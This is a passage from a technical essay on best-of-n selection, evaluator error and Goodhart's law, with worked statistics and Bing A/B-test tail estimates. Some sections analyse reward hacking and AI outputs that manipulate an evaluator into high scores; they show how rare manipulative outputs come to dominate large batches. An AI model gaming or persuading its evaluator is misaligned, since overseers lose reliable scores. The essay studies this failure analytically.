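Timidity has strange results even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose ten billion extra years of happy life would take someone very close to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas show that this person could prefer a coin toss that offers ten billion happy years on heads to one that offers 10^80, to avoid one extra second of misery on tails. The value of helping people now could also depend on how well things went long ago in remote galaxies. If enough good things had happened there, the world would already be near its ceiling, and greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives would add almost no value.

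They also consider a lottery with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose it is changed so that a win has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. This looks like a clear improvement. After a thousand such changes, each saving ten times as many lives in the likely case and one fewer in the unlikely case, the lottery has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can rank this below the original lottery, so it must reject at least one of the apparent improvements.

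Recklessness has its own problems. For a player with unbounded utility, the St Petersburg gamble is better than any prize it can yield, so the player would always trade the prize just won for another play. Reckless agents also tend to prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that is nearly certain that infinite benefits are impossible, yet devotes almost all its resources to researching them and forgoes a finite utopia. If someone handles uncertainty about which theory of value is right by maximising expected utility, even a little credence in an unbounded theory makes their preferences reckless.

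Beckstead and Thomas don't resolve the paradox. Even if the argument for bounded utility succeeded, it would only show that a ceiling exists. A utility function that levels off at ten billion years of happy life would not noticeably affect the choice between two compilers, or even two cancer drugs. The argument matters more to someone who would pay a high price for a very heavy tail. Suppose value is Pareto with α = 1 and minimum 1, and anything above a trillion counts as a trillion. An unselected output is then worth about 29 on average, but about half of that comes from outputs worth more than a million, which occur once in a million draws. A user with a much lower ceiling should pay much less.

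### How error behaves under a ceiling

A ceiling on value also reduces how much error an evaluator can have before extreme selection fails. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove what happens as n rises without limit when true value lies between a minimum and a maximum and the error is independent of it. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If p(t) is the probability density of the error at t, they define the hazard slope as

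ψ(t) = −(d/dt) ln p(t).

The hazard slope is the proportional rate at which errors become less common as they grow. A slope of 0.05 at some size means errors one unit larger are about 5% less common. For normal error with standard deviation σ, the slope at error size t is t/σ², which increases without limit. Laplace error has an exponential tail on each side of zero, with density proportional to e^(−|t|/b), so its slope is 1/b at every positive t. For Pareto error with index α, the slope is (α + 1)/t, which shrinks towards zero.

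The proof has four main steps:

1. An output with score u and value v must have an error of u − v. By Bayes' rule, the probability of value v given score u is proportional to its original probability times exp(∫ψ(t) dt), where the integral runs from u − v to u.
2. Because value is bounded, the errors that could explain the score all lie in a window of fixed width. As u rises, this window moves out along the tail, where ψ is close to its limit λ. The integral therefore approaches λv.
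3. The expected value of an output with a very high score therefore approaches E[V · e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)], which is an average of V that gives extra weight to high values.
4. The winning score rises without limit as n grows, so the expected value of the winner approaches the same number.

If λ is infinite, as for normal error, all the weight goes to the highest values and the winner's expected value approaches the ceiling. If λ is positive and finite, as for Laplace error, the expected value levels off between the average and the ceiling. If λ is zero, as for Pareto, lognormal and Student-t errors, the weights become equal and the expected value approaches the average, which is called catastrophic Goodhart.

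Suppose half of all outputs are correct, with value 1, and half are wrong, with value 0. The odds that an output with score u is correct are then exp(∫ψ(t) dt), with the integral running from u − 1 to u. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

| Error | Hazard slope for t > 0 | Correct at score 2 | Correct at score 10 | Correct at score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | t | 82% | 99.99% | almost 100% |
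| Laplace, scale 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4t/(3 + t²) | 75% | 60% | 51% |

With Student-t error, a score of 10 is weaker evidence that an output is correct than a score of 2. A wrong output scores 10 if its error is 10, and a correct one if its error is 9, but errors of 10 are only about a third less common than errors of 9. At a score of 100 the difference is about 4%, so the score is almost useless for telling whether the output is correct.

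Selection approaches its limit at a very different speed in each of the three cases. In the Laplace case, the winner's expected value is within 0.02 of its plateau after ten candidates, so more candidates add almost nothing. With normal error, the winner's value approaches the ceiling extremely slowly. If value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error has standard deviation 1, the formula of Gui and colleagues puts the winner about 0.2 below the ceiling at a million candidates and more than 0.1 below it at a trillion. With Student-t error, the best number of candidates is small. In the example with correct and wrong outputs, it is 11 for three degrees of freedom. The chance that the winner is correct falls to about 58% by 1,000 candidates and to 51% by a million.

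A small amount of heavy-tailed error eventually has the same effect. Suppose an evaluator's errors are normal, except that one output in a million triggers a fault with Pareto errors. In a batch of 10,000, the fault changes the winner's expected value by at most 1% of the range from worst to best. But as n grows without limit, the winner almost always comes from a fault, and its expected value returns to the average. Gui and colleagues conclude that testing best-of-n up to any given batch size cannot rule out a decline at larger sizes. Their simulations show the same three patterns, and they also prove that normal error can make selection worse than random if its spread depends on true value.

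The theorem changes the result in one of the optimists' best examples if value has a ceiling. When value is Pareto with index 1.5, error is Pareto with index 2.5 and both have a minimum of 1, nearly every very high score comes from value. If any value above 1,000 counts as 1,000, about one output in 32,000 reaches the ceiling. A batch of a million contains about 32 of these outputs, and one of them almost always has the highest score. But errors have no ceiling, and about one in 32 million exceeds 1,000. In a batch of a billion, about 30 outputs have errors that large, and one of them almost certainly has the highest score. The expected value of that top-scoring output is only about 3, the same as for an unselected output. So a heavier tail of value protects the user only if it extends as far as the errors do.

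### A distant ceiling

Optimists can answer that a million candidates are far fewer than a billion. If the ceiling in that example were a million instead of 1,000, a user would need about 10^15 candidates before errors took over. A ceiling doesn't matter until selection reaches it, and below it value can follow a heavy tail as closely as any unbounded quantity does.

War casualties, an example from outside AI, are bounded because a war can't kill more people than are alive. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) nevertheless finds that casualties behave like a very heavy-tailed variable until they approach that limit. For wars above the lower thresholds in the study, the estimated true mean is almost three times the average of the recorded wars, because the record contains too few of the largest possible wars. If the value of an AI system's outputs had a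 similar distribution, the average of past outputs would probably be lower than the true mean, despite the ceiling.

A Pareto distribution with α = 1, a minimum of 1 and a ceiling of 1,000 shows where the gains from selection end. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) distinguishes two ways to impose the ceiling. In the first, better outputs can exist but count only as 1,000, as when users stop caring about improvements. In the second, no output can exceed 1,000, so every draw comes from the part of the distribution below the ceiling. The table shows the expected value of the best output under a perfect evaluator.

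| Number of draws | Better outputs count as 1,000 | Better outputs don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 51 | 41 |
| 100 | 278 | 202 |
| 1,000 | 852 | 597 |
| 3,000 | 989 | 786 |
| 10,000 | almost 1,000 | 916 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 1,000 | 999 |

Up to about 100 draws, the best output improves almost as much as it would without a ceiling. If outputs above the ceiling of 1,000 are counted as 1,000, little is left to gain after 3,000 draws, because one output in a thousand reaches the ceiling and 3,000 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one. If outputs above the ceiling don't exist, the best output approaches it more slowly, but going from 10,000 draws to a million still adds less than 10% to the typical best. Without a ceiling, the same increase in draws would multiply the typical best by 100.

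More generally, if the ceiling is H times the minimum, a fraction H^(−α) of Pareto draws reach it, so the gains from further draws mostly end after a few multiples of H^α draws. With α = 2 and the same ceiling of 1,000, they mostly end after a few million draws instead of a few thousand. A lighter tail gives smaller gains, but they continue over more draws because fewer outputs reach the ceiling.

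*On the Truncated Pareto Distribution with applications* (2008) describes a test for whether a distribution has a ceiling, based on the largest observation. If n values come from an unbounded Pareto distribution with minimum m and tail exponent α, the chance that none exceeds x is about exp(−n(m/x)^α). Suppose a developer measures the true value of 10,000 outputs, knows that α is 1, and finds that the best is worth 1,000 times the minimum. Without a ceiling, about ten outputs should exceed that level, and the chance that none does is about one in 22,000, which is strong evidence of a ceiling. With the same maximum from only 1,000 outputs, the chance would be 37%, so the result would not be evidence of a ceiling.

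*Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions* (2015) draws a similar distinction between rough truncation, where the ceiling is only a few times higher than the large values in the sample, and light truncation, where it is far above them. Under light truncation, the ordinary methods for unbounded Pareto tails remain appropriate. *Fitting tails affected by truncation* (2016) adds that light truncation is practically impossible to distinguish from no truncation. These findings support extreme selection only up to the size of the sample. A ceiling that is undetectable in a thousand outputs has little effect on the value of selecting among them, but it could still mean that most of the next million are not worth generating.

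### How low the ceiling must be

To argue against extreme selection in practice, someone who thinks value is bounded has to show that selection reaches the ceiling within the user's budget. With a perfect evaluator and a budget of n candidates, that requires clearly more than one output in n to be close to the ceiling, on the scale the user cares about. Arguments from the finite size of the world or the St Petersburg gamble don't come near to establishing this, but a measured success rate can. If 30% of a system's programs pass every test the user cares about, a batch of ten has a 97% chance of containing one that does, so there is little point in generating a million.

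The question is harder to settle for open-ended research because nobody knows how valuable the best possible idea would be. Showing that there is a limit would require evidence that the best ideas are worth only a few times as much as good ones, or that users stop benefiting once ideas are about that much better. If the value of a few hundred ideas had no obvious ceiling, one could still appear among a million, but generating a few hundred more would be justified.

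If the evaluator is unreliable, even a higher ceiling on value is enough to keep extreme selection from paying. In the example with value index 1.5, error index 2.5 and a ceiling of 1,000, errors start to determine the winner at around 30 million candidates. If the errors are ten times as large, they do so at around 100,000, and the winner in a batch of a million is almost certainly an ordinary output with a huge error in its score.

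## When errors are heavier still, or grow with value

Thomas Kwa, who proved the theorems on catastrophic Goodhart with two colleagues, expects evaluators' errors to have a heavier tail than value by default. He gave two reasons in an online discussion of that work. The first is that Goodhart's law applies so often. Most metrics, he argued, work only because people notice when they stop tracking the goal and improve them. The second is that reward hacking, in which an AI system in training finds a way to earn reward without doing what its designers wanted, often yields very high rewards. If Kwa is right, extreme selection won't work well even when value is heavy-tailed, because errors will still produce most of the highest scores.

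The person he was answering thought that value and error both have extremely heavy tails of about the same weight. That would be much better for the user, because when two Pareto tails are that close in weight, average value keeps rising with the threshold even if most of the top scorers are poor.

Kwa's first reason is weak evidence about tails. Many familiar metrics fail because people change their behaviour to raise them, but candidates from a fixed AI system don't adapt to the metric. Reward hacking is better evidence, since a reward far above anything honest work could earn is a very large error. But a system in training repeats and refines whatever raised its reward, while best-of-n selection can pick only exploits the system already produces. A system trained this way may produce many of them.

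Kwa also allowed that errors might be smaller than value if the reward model is as capable as the system it judges and its developers keep updating it with new data. Someone using best-of-n can do some of this by hand, by checking the top-scoring outputs, correcting the evaluator and scoring the batch again. Ten rounds of correction remove all the large errors if ten kinds of trick cause them, but no number of rounds is enough if every batch contains a new kind.

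He didn't expect errors to be independent of value either. When errors produce nearly all the high scores, the expected value of a selected output is roughly

E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ E[V | X ≥ t],

the average value of the outputs that the evaluator overrates most. Under independence this is just the average value of all outputs. Without independence it could be almost anything, and the other person in the discussion concluded that nobody can predict what extreme selection will do.

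### When accuracy depends on value

Normal errors are the optimists' best case only if they are equally large for good and bad outputs. In the 2023 discussion of Thomas and Kwa's post, someone asked whether it would be enough for errors to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. A reply gave a counterexample in which the outputs' values follow a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 for outputs with values between −1 and 1, which are about 68% of the total, and zero for all others.

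This evaluator is never noisier than one that makes errors of variance 4 on every output. But it gives a score above 10 only when the true value is above 10, which happens about once in 10^23 outputs, or when a mediocre output receives an error of more than 9, which happens about once in 2.3 million. Essentially every score above 10 therefore belongs to a mediocre output.

| Score threshold | Expected value, errors only on mediocre outputs | Expected value, same errors on all outputs |
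|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.1 |

In the limit, the expected value approaches 1, not zero as the reply suggested. Among the mediocre outputs the error is normal and independent of value, so very hard selection favours the best of them, which are worth just under 1. This isn't strictly catastrophic Goodhart, but the user never gets the excellent outputs, and the gains would have no limit if errors were equal on all outputs.

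The reply's broader point still holds after the correction. When value has a thinner tail than normal error, selection works only because the evaluator overrates excellent outputs as much as mediocre ones. If the error variance is 4 for every output, an output that scores 10 has an average value of 2 and an average error of 8. Excellent outputs also need a large positive error to win, so they are less likely to be selected if the evaluator judges them accurately.

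Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded value. Suppose the errors of outputs with value v are normal with standard deviation σ(v). The logarithm of the probability density of a score u is then

−u²/(2σ(v)²) + u·v/σ(v)² + terms that don't grow with u.

As u grows, the first term, which depends only on how noisy the evaluator is at v, outweighs the second, which contains the value itself. So if a single value has the largest error variance, the winner's value converges to it. Selection therefore finds the best outputs if the evaluator is noisiest about them, but it finds the worst if the evaluator is noisiest about those.

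Suppose half of all outputs are good, with value 1 and errors of standard deviation 1, and half are poor, with value 0 and errors of standard deviation 1.5. An output that scores 2 has a 69% chance of being good. That chance falls to 37% at a score of 4, 12% at 5, and less than 2% at 6. About one output in 4,300 scores above 5, so the top scorer from a batch of several thousand is usually poor.

Gui and colleagues also simulated this kind of error, with values spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 and batches of up to 512 candidates. They set the correlation between score and value at six levels from 0.5 to 0.95. When the noise was largest for the best outputs, the winner's value was highest at 512 candidates in all six cases. When the noise was largest for the worst outputs, the winner's value peaked and then fell in four of the six. It peaked at 4 candidates with a correlation of 0.5 and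 at 32 with a correlation of 0.8. In the worst case, the winner from 512 candidates was worse than a random pick. The evaluator with a correlation of 0.8 ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have exposed the problem. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the winner's value had not declined by 512 candidates, though the theorem implies that it eventually must.

Errors can also depend on value through their average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study value and error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. If a is larger than b, the expected value of the outputs that pass a high threshold t is approximately

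t · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The covariance changes how fast value grows but doesn't stop it from growing. It is positive when the evaluator overrates good outputs and underrates bad ones, and negative when the evaluator does the reverse. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.5.

| Covariance | Expected value per point of a high score | Expected value of the top scorer of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.4 |
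| 0 | 0.67 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 2.9 |

Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that negative covariance raises the expected value at a given score. But it also narrows the spread of scores, so the top score in a batch of a given size is lower. The exaggerating evaluator is better for best-of-n selection.

The condition that a is larger than b also matters. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the expected value by a quarter of a point. This evaluator gives better outputs lower scores on average, so the user would do better to keep the lowest-scoring output.

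### Outputs that persuade the evaluator

A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post doubted that errors would behave like random noise. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary circumstances, but it can stop working elsewhere. Smiles on human-looking faces are normally a sign of happy people, but they wouldn't be in a world where lifelike dummies far outnumbered people. Similarly, an expert can judge an ordinary alignment proposal well, but if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's opinion no longer depends on its quality in the usual way.

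In the discussion, Kwa and Thomas say they assumed independence partly because it made the proofs easier, but also because some errors are approximately independent and the reasoning extends to other cases. That defence is reasonable for a noisy experiment but weaker for an AI system that may have learned to write what evaluators like.

Even very rare manipulation can determine the best batch size. Suppose ordinary outputs have standard normal value and standard normal error, but one output in 10,000 manipulates the evaluator into giving it a score of 20, though its true value is −5. In a batch of 100, a manipulative output appears about 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring output has an average value of 1.7. In a batch of 1,000, one appears almost 10% of the time, and the average falls to 1.6. In a batch of 10,000, one appears 63% of the time, and the average is −2.2. The best batch size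 is a few hundred. The errors on ordinary outputs are light-tailed and independent, so studying them wouldn't reveal this risk.

The second case in Majka and El-Mhamdi can serve as a model of outputs that put their effort into persuasion instead of substance. Value is exponential with mean 1, and the error has a Pareto tail, but the largest errors go to the least valuable outputs. In the version where the error has tail index 2 and minimum 1, an output of value v has an error above x with probability

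P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v(x² − 1)) for x ≥ 1.

Errors above 3 occur in about three in 10,000 outputs worth 1 and in 92% of outputs worth 0.01. About one output in 400 scores above 20, and these outputs are worth 0.0025 on average, compared with 1 for a random pick. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the strong Goodhart's law, because selection drives value towards its minimum.

They also find that the average value of the selected outputs falls faster as the threshold rises when the error has a lighter tail, because fewer outputs then pass a given threshold. If the user instead keeps the top 1 in 10,000 outputs, their average value is about 0.0001 whether the tail index is 2 or 1.5. The damage here comes from the link between low value and large error, and the weight of the error's tail hardly matters.

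Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that this regime is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI systems under strong optimisation. They reason that developers can't specify exactly what they want, that training never satisfies the specification exactly, and that the resulting gap is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They add that nobody can tell in advance at what point more optimisation starts to do harm.

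The argument is more convincing about the existence of a gap than about what the gap looks like. The worst outcome also depends on another specific condition, that the outputs the evaluator greatly overrates are worse than average. They are also mainly concerned with training. A user of best-of-n can use a slower, better evaluator to compare the winners of small and large batches, and stop when larger batches no longer help. But as Gui and colleagues showed, such a test guarantees nothing about batches larger than those tested.

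Majka and El-Mhamdi have no result for heavy-tailed value when errors may depend on that value. The optimists' argument relies on this case, and in one version of it the dependence supports their argument.

### Errors that multiply value

If an evaluator's errors are multiplicative, it might score an idea at three times its true value. Its score is U = V · Y, where V is the true value and Y is the error factor. The additive error is then V(Y − 1), which grows with V even if Y is independent of V.

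Let ln V and ln Y be independent and normal, with mean zero and the same variance s². The typical value, the typical factor and the typical score are then all 1. The value that a high score implies follows in three steps:

1. Taking logarithms gives ln U = ln V + ln Y, which is the familiar model with normal value and normal error.
2. Since ln V and ln Y have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of their sum, so E[ln V | U = u] = ½ ln u.
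3. Given the score, ln V is normal, so its mean is also its median. Reversing the logarithm makes the median value √u.

An output that scores 100 times the typical score therefore has a median value of about 10 times the typical value. At that median, the user has overestimated the output tenfold, but it is still excellent. Its mean value is higher, at √u · e^(s²/4), which is about 12.8 times the typical value when s is 1.

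Comparing the tails of error and value would have given the wrong prediction here. The logarithm of the score has variance 2s², twice that of value, and in the upper tail the additive error behaves like the score, so it has a much heavier tail than value. If an error with the same distribution were independent of value, the result would be catastrophic Goodhart. But with multiplicative error, the expected value rises without limit, because even a very large factor can't give a worthless output a high score.

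With s = 1, the top scorer of 1,000 is typically worth about 10 times the median output, and the top scorer of a million about 31 times. A perfect evaluator would find outputs worth about 26 and 130 times the median. If the logarithm of the factor has standard deviation τ instead of s, the median value at score u is

u^(s²/(s² + τ²)).

For τ = 2s, a score of 100 implies a median value of only 2.5. Selection is still worthwhile with a very noisy judge, but the gains grow slowly.

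The case for extreme selection is even stronger if value is Pareto. Suppose α = 2 and the evaluator's error multiplies value by a lognormal factor whose logarithm has standard deviation 1. A user who keeps a small fraction of outputs then gets about 61% of the value that a perfect evaluator would deliver, however small the fraction. The best outputs are so far ahead of the rest that error factors of ordinary size seldom change which ones rank highest.

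If the factor has the heavier Pareto tail, the expected value of the selected outputs levels off as selection gets stricter. With an index of 3 for value and 1.5 for the factor, it levels off at 3, twice the average of 1.5 for all outputs. It can't fall below that average, because a more valuable output needs a smaller factor to pass the threshold.

So for positive values, it is enough for optimists to show that the evaluator's factor varies less than value does, or not much more. They don't need to show that errors are smaller than value or lighter in the tail. But this holds only if the factor is unrelated to value. A manipulative proposal that is worth almost nothing but receives a huge score has a huge factor, and the error being multiplicative does not stop that proposal from being selected.

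### When the worst outputs are also extreme

A real evaluator can rate a bad output as good, an error that multiplying by a positive factor can't produce. The harm depends on how bad outputs can be. With independent error, extreme selection at worst yields an average output. One reader of Thomas and Kwa's post thought this hardly catastrophic, but the reply was that an average output may itself be very bad. For a superintelligent system, acting at random could mean putting the whole world into a random state.

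Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have, often argue that the best charitable interventions do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) reply in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the usual arguments for this, from extreme examples, systematic studies and inefficient markets, also support a heavy tail of interventions that do enormous harm.

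Their own arguments include the familiar one that a product of many factors is roughly lognormal. Multiplication explains why some effects are huge, but not whether they are good. If every hospital adopts a medical guideline, that multiplies the good it does if it is right, but also the harm it does if it is wrong.

Errors can also grow with value when a project crowds out a better one. Someone who takes on an important problem may discourage a more competent person from working on it. If the project then fails, the loss is as large as the success would have been. This can happen with AI research plans too, if a laboratory commits most of its staff to the top-scoring plan and drops the one that would have worked.

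If harm is heavy-tailed, a class of interventions can do net harm even when nearly every member does good. If 999 outputs in 1,000 are worth 10 each and the other costs 20,000, the average is about −10. Kokotajlo and Oprea make this point against the philosopher William MacAskill, who had claimed that the value of a class is roughly that of its best member. MacAskill's claim holds for someone with a perfect evaluator, who can use the best member and discard the rest. With an imperfect evaluator, the worst members also affect the value of the class, to the extent that the evaluator rates them as the best.

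Suppose 90% of outputs are beneficial, and their benefit follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and minimum 1. The other 10% are harmful, and their harm follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and the same minimum. The evaluator always judges the size of an effect correctly, but it mistakes 20% of harmful outputs for beneficial ones, so it classifies 98% of all outputs correctly.

| Score above | Share of outputs that pass | Harmful outputs among them | Their average true value |
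|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 7% | 17 |
| 100 | 1 in 9,100 | 18% | 110 |
| 400 | 1 in 120,000 | 31% | 185 |
| 900 | 1 in 540,000 | 40% | 0 |
| 2,500 | 1 in 3.3 million | 53% | −1,600 |

Hard selection appears very successful up to a selection rate of about one in a hundred thousand. Beyond one in half a million, the average becomes negative and keeps falling without limit. If harm had the same tail index as benefit, only about 2% of the passing outputs would be harmful at every threshold, and selection would remain worthwhile on average. Even then, about one in 45 selected outputs would do harm as large as the benefit its score indicated. Kokotajlo and Oprea don't claim that harm has the heavier tail, and their arguments don't establish which tail is heavier.

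An evaluator can also confuse good with bad when its error is proportional to the size of the effect. Gui and colleagues model the score as U = V(1 + ε), where V is the true value and ε is normal. Since ε can fall below −1, a harmful output sometimes gets a positive score. If the worst possible output is further from zero than the best, the worst outputs have the noisiest scores, and selection converges on them. In their simulations, values were symmetric around zero, and the value of the selected outputs did not decline. When the noise is equal at both extremes, the small V term in U = V + Vε favours the good extreme.

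This failure may appear only in an enormous batch. Suppose half of all outputs are worth 2, half are worth −3, and ε has standard deviation 1. Outputs worth −3 become the majority only at scores above about 12.5, and roughly one output in ten million scores that high. A user who picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs is better off than one who ignores the score.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that act on an imperfect proxy reward. Unless the proxy is specified with an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will cause a catastrophe, and would do better to ignore it. But under a mild condition, for any number of bits, some proxy lets a sufficiently limited agent improve on present performance. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

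In best-of-n selection, a small batch limits the risk from evaluator errors. If one output in a million is disastrous, a batch of 100 leads to disaster at most once in 10,000 times, however badly the evaluator errs. With a batch of a million, the user depends entirely on the evaluator to recognise a disastrous output.

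## How heavy the tail of value is where it has been measured

Nobody observes true value directly. Researchers have trial results, revenue figures or citation counts, each of which is value plus some error, so a handful of enormous results could reflect either high value or large errors. To tell which, a researcher needs independent knowledge of the error. Online experiments are the best source of data, since companies run thousands of them and can calculate how noisy each one is. Studies of health and social programmes cover more important kinds of value, but their errors are larger and harder to describe.

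### Estimating a tail index

The simplest method is a rank plot. The researcher sorts the results from largest to smallest and plots the logarithm of each result's rank against the logarithm of its size. The points of a Pareto distribution lie near a straight line with slope −α. A more reliable estimate uses the k results x₁, …, x_k that exceed some cut-off m:

α ≈ k / (ln(x₁/m) + … + ln(x_k/m)).

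This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the α that makes the observed results most probable. If five results are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 12 times the cut-off, their natural logarithms add up to 5.0, so the estimate is 5/5.0 = 1.0. With k results above the cut-off, the standard error is roughly α/√k, which is 45% of the estimate for five results, 18% for 30 and 5% for 400. Only results above the cut-off are used, so a dataset of a thousand may supply just 30.

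A single faulty measurement can make the tail look heavier than it is. If 29 results fit α = 3 exactly, adding one erroneous result at 50 times the cut-off lowers the estimate of α to 2.2.

Even clean data rarely show whether a tail is Pareto or lognormal. In both distributions in the table, the top 20% of outputs account for 80% of the total value. The table's figures are multiples of the median.

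| How rare the output is | Pareto, α = 1.16 | Lognormal (log has standard deviation 1.68) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 29 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 212 | 181 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,540 | 520 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 82,000 | 3,000 |

The Pareto and lognormal values differ by less than a fifth at one in a thousand. The best of 1,000 Pareto draws varies far more than that by chance, with an upper quartile about four times its lower quartile. At one in a million, the Pareto value is 27 times the lognormal value, but a thousand results are too few to show that difference.

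In principle, the rank plot can be used to tell a lognormal from a power law, because the lognormal's line bends. Its slope corresponds to a tail index of about 0.8 at the top fifth of outputs, 2.0 at the top thousandth and 2.9 at the top millionth. But with 30 points in the tail, the bend is hard to tell from scatter.

### Separating value from noise

If each result's noise is normal with a known size, a researcher can infer the distribution of true values from the results. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) describes the standard method, empirical Bayes, which estimates the mean and spread of true effects from past experiments and then pulls each new result towards that mean. Its classical form assumes that all true effects come from one normal distribution, but according to the paper, experiments often don't share a common distribution. This matters for tails too, because pooling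 many cautious ideas with a few bold ones can make the tail look heavy even if each group is normal.

A normal prior also rules out a heavy tail before anyone looks at the data. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) calls this prior a strong assumption and reports evidence that the effects of product changes have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

Researchers can estimate the tail from the data instead. They take a family of distributions with different tail indices, add the known noise to each, and see which makes the measured results most probable. This works because normal noise can't produce a Pareto tail, so if the noise is normal, a heavy tail in the results must come from the true effects.

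Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, describe two methods that don't require a formula for the distribution of true value. One uses Tweedie's formula. If m(u) is the density of measured results at u, and every result has normal noise with standard deviation σ, then

E[V | U = u] = u + σ² · (d/du) ln m(u).

Where large results are rarer than small ones, the derivative is negative, so the formula lowers the estimate. For a density with a Pareto tail, it lowers the estimate by the small discount that Kulkarni and colleagues derive.

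The other method randomly splits the users in each experiment into two halves and uses the result from one half to predict the result from the other. The halves share the true effect but not the noise, so whatever is predictable reflects the true effect. Someone could do the same calculation with two scores for each AI output, but any error the scores shared would look like value.

### Bing's experiments

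The most detailed measurement of this kind comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studied Bing's A/B tests, which randomly show some users the current version of a product and others a changed version. It included only tests of changes to search ranking and the user interface, run on English-speaking users in the United States. It excluded tests that lasted less than a week or more than four weeks, and any that showed signs of a technical fault. This left 1,466 tests with an average of 19 million users each.

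Their main measure is the success rate, the share of a user's searches that find what the user was looking for. Bing is a mature product, so most changes to it hardly affect this rate. The average measured effect was 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.063%. But practitioners value a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The measured changes were far from normally distributed. The middle half spanned 0.036%, compared with 0.085% for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The largest improvement was 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations above the mean. Even the least precise test had a standard error of 0.099%, so ordinary sampling noise can't explain a result that large.

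A technical fault can distort a test's result. For example, if a test redirects users to the new version of a page but not to the old one, the new version takes longer to load and looks worse than it is. Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge that if the true effects were normally distributed, a few such faults could make them look heavy-tailed. They removed suspicious tests for that reason, but other faulty results may remain, and the tail estimate depends on a small number of extreme results.

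To remove the sampling noise, they assumed that the true effect of an idea is M + s · T, where T follows a Student-t distribution with α degrees of freedom, whose tails behave like those of a Pareto distribution with index α. They estimated M, s and α together by maximum likelihood, using each test's own standard error. They repeated this for five other measures of user behavior, three short-run and two long-run.

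| Measure | Standard deviation of results | Average standard error | Estimated tail index of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.063% | 0.029% | 1.15 |
| Short-run measure 1 | 0.045% | 0.025% | 1.22 |
| Short-run measure 2 | 0.596% | 0.103% | 0.84 |
| Short-run measure 3 | 0.078% | 0.044% | 1.32 |
| Long-run measure 1 | 0.158% | 0.158% | 4.0 |
| Long-run measure 2 | 0.083% | 0.092% | 3.8 |

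With an index as low as 1.15, the mean is finite but the variance is not, and doubling the value of the best idea takes only about 2.2 times as many ideas. The 2019 overview uses a later estimate of 1.31, which leads to nearly the same conclusions. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, a blog post that quotes a later version of the Bing paper, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains. The 2019 overview also cites studies that found heavy tails in experiments at Facebook and eBay.

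These figures are hard to use as evidence about V because only the success rate has a well-measured tail, and the success rate is itself a proxy score. Engineers at Bing consider long-run engagement more important, but they usually decide on short-run measures because long-run engagement is so hard to shift. In the table, the spread of the long-run results is no larger than their standard error, so noise alone could account for nearly all of it. The estimates near 4 might mean that ideas have lighter-tailed effects on long-run engagement, or they might only reflect how little information the data contain.

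The Student-t model also assumes part of the answer. All its members have Pareto tails, so the fit could not have produced a lognormal tail. It is symmetric, so it gives harmful ideas the same tail index as good ones, although the largest measured drop in the success rate was only 0.22%. Azevedo and colleagues explain that they had to assume a form for the distribution because, without one, the best fit puts all its probability on a finite number of points, at most one per experiment, and so never has a heavy tail.

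The fit can't hold indefinitely far into the tail. With the parameters in the 2019 overview, about one idea in a million would raise the success rate by half. A mature search engine may have no room for such an improvement, since users presumably find what they want in most searches already. The estimate is evidence about the best of a thousand or so ideas.

Within that range, the tail greatly affects how much to trust a good result. The next table compares the heavy-tailed model with a normal model that has roughly the same mean and variance as the true effects. The table uses the overview's figures for a typical Bing test with 20 million users.

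| Measured improvement | Estimated true improvement, heavy tail | Estimated true improvement, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.054% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.081% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.5% | 0.50% | 0.20% |

A measured improvement of 0.054% would pass the usual test of statistical significance, but under the heavy-tailed model four-fifths of it is probably luck. Under the same model, more than half of a measured 0.081% improvement is probably real, as is nearly all of a 0.5% improvement. The normal model shrinks every estimate by about the same proportion, so it overestimates the effects of ordinary ideas and badly underestimates those of the best ones.

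### Many small tests or a few large ones

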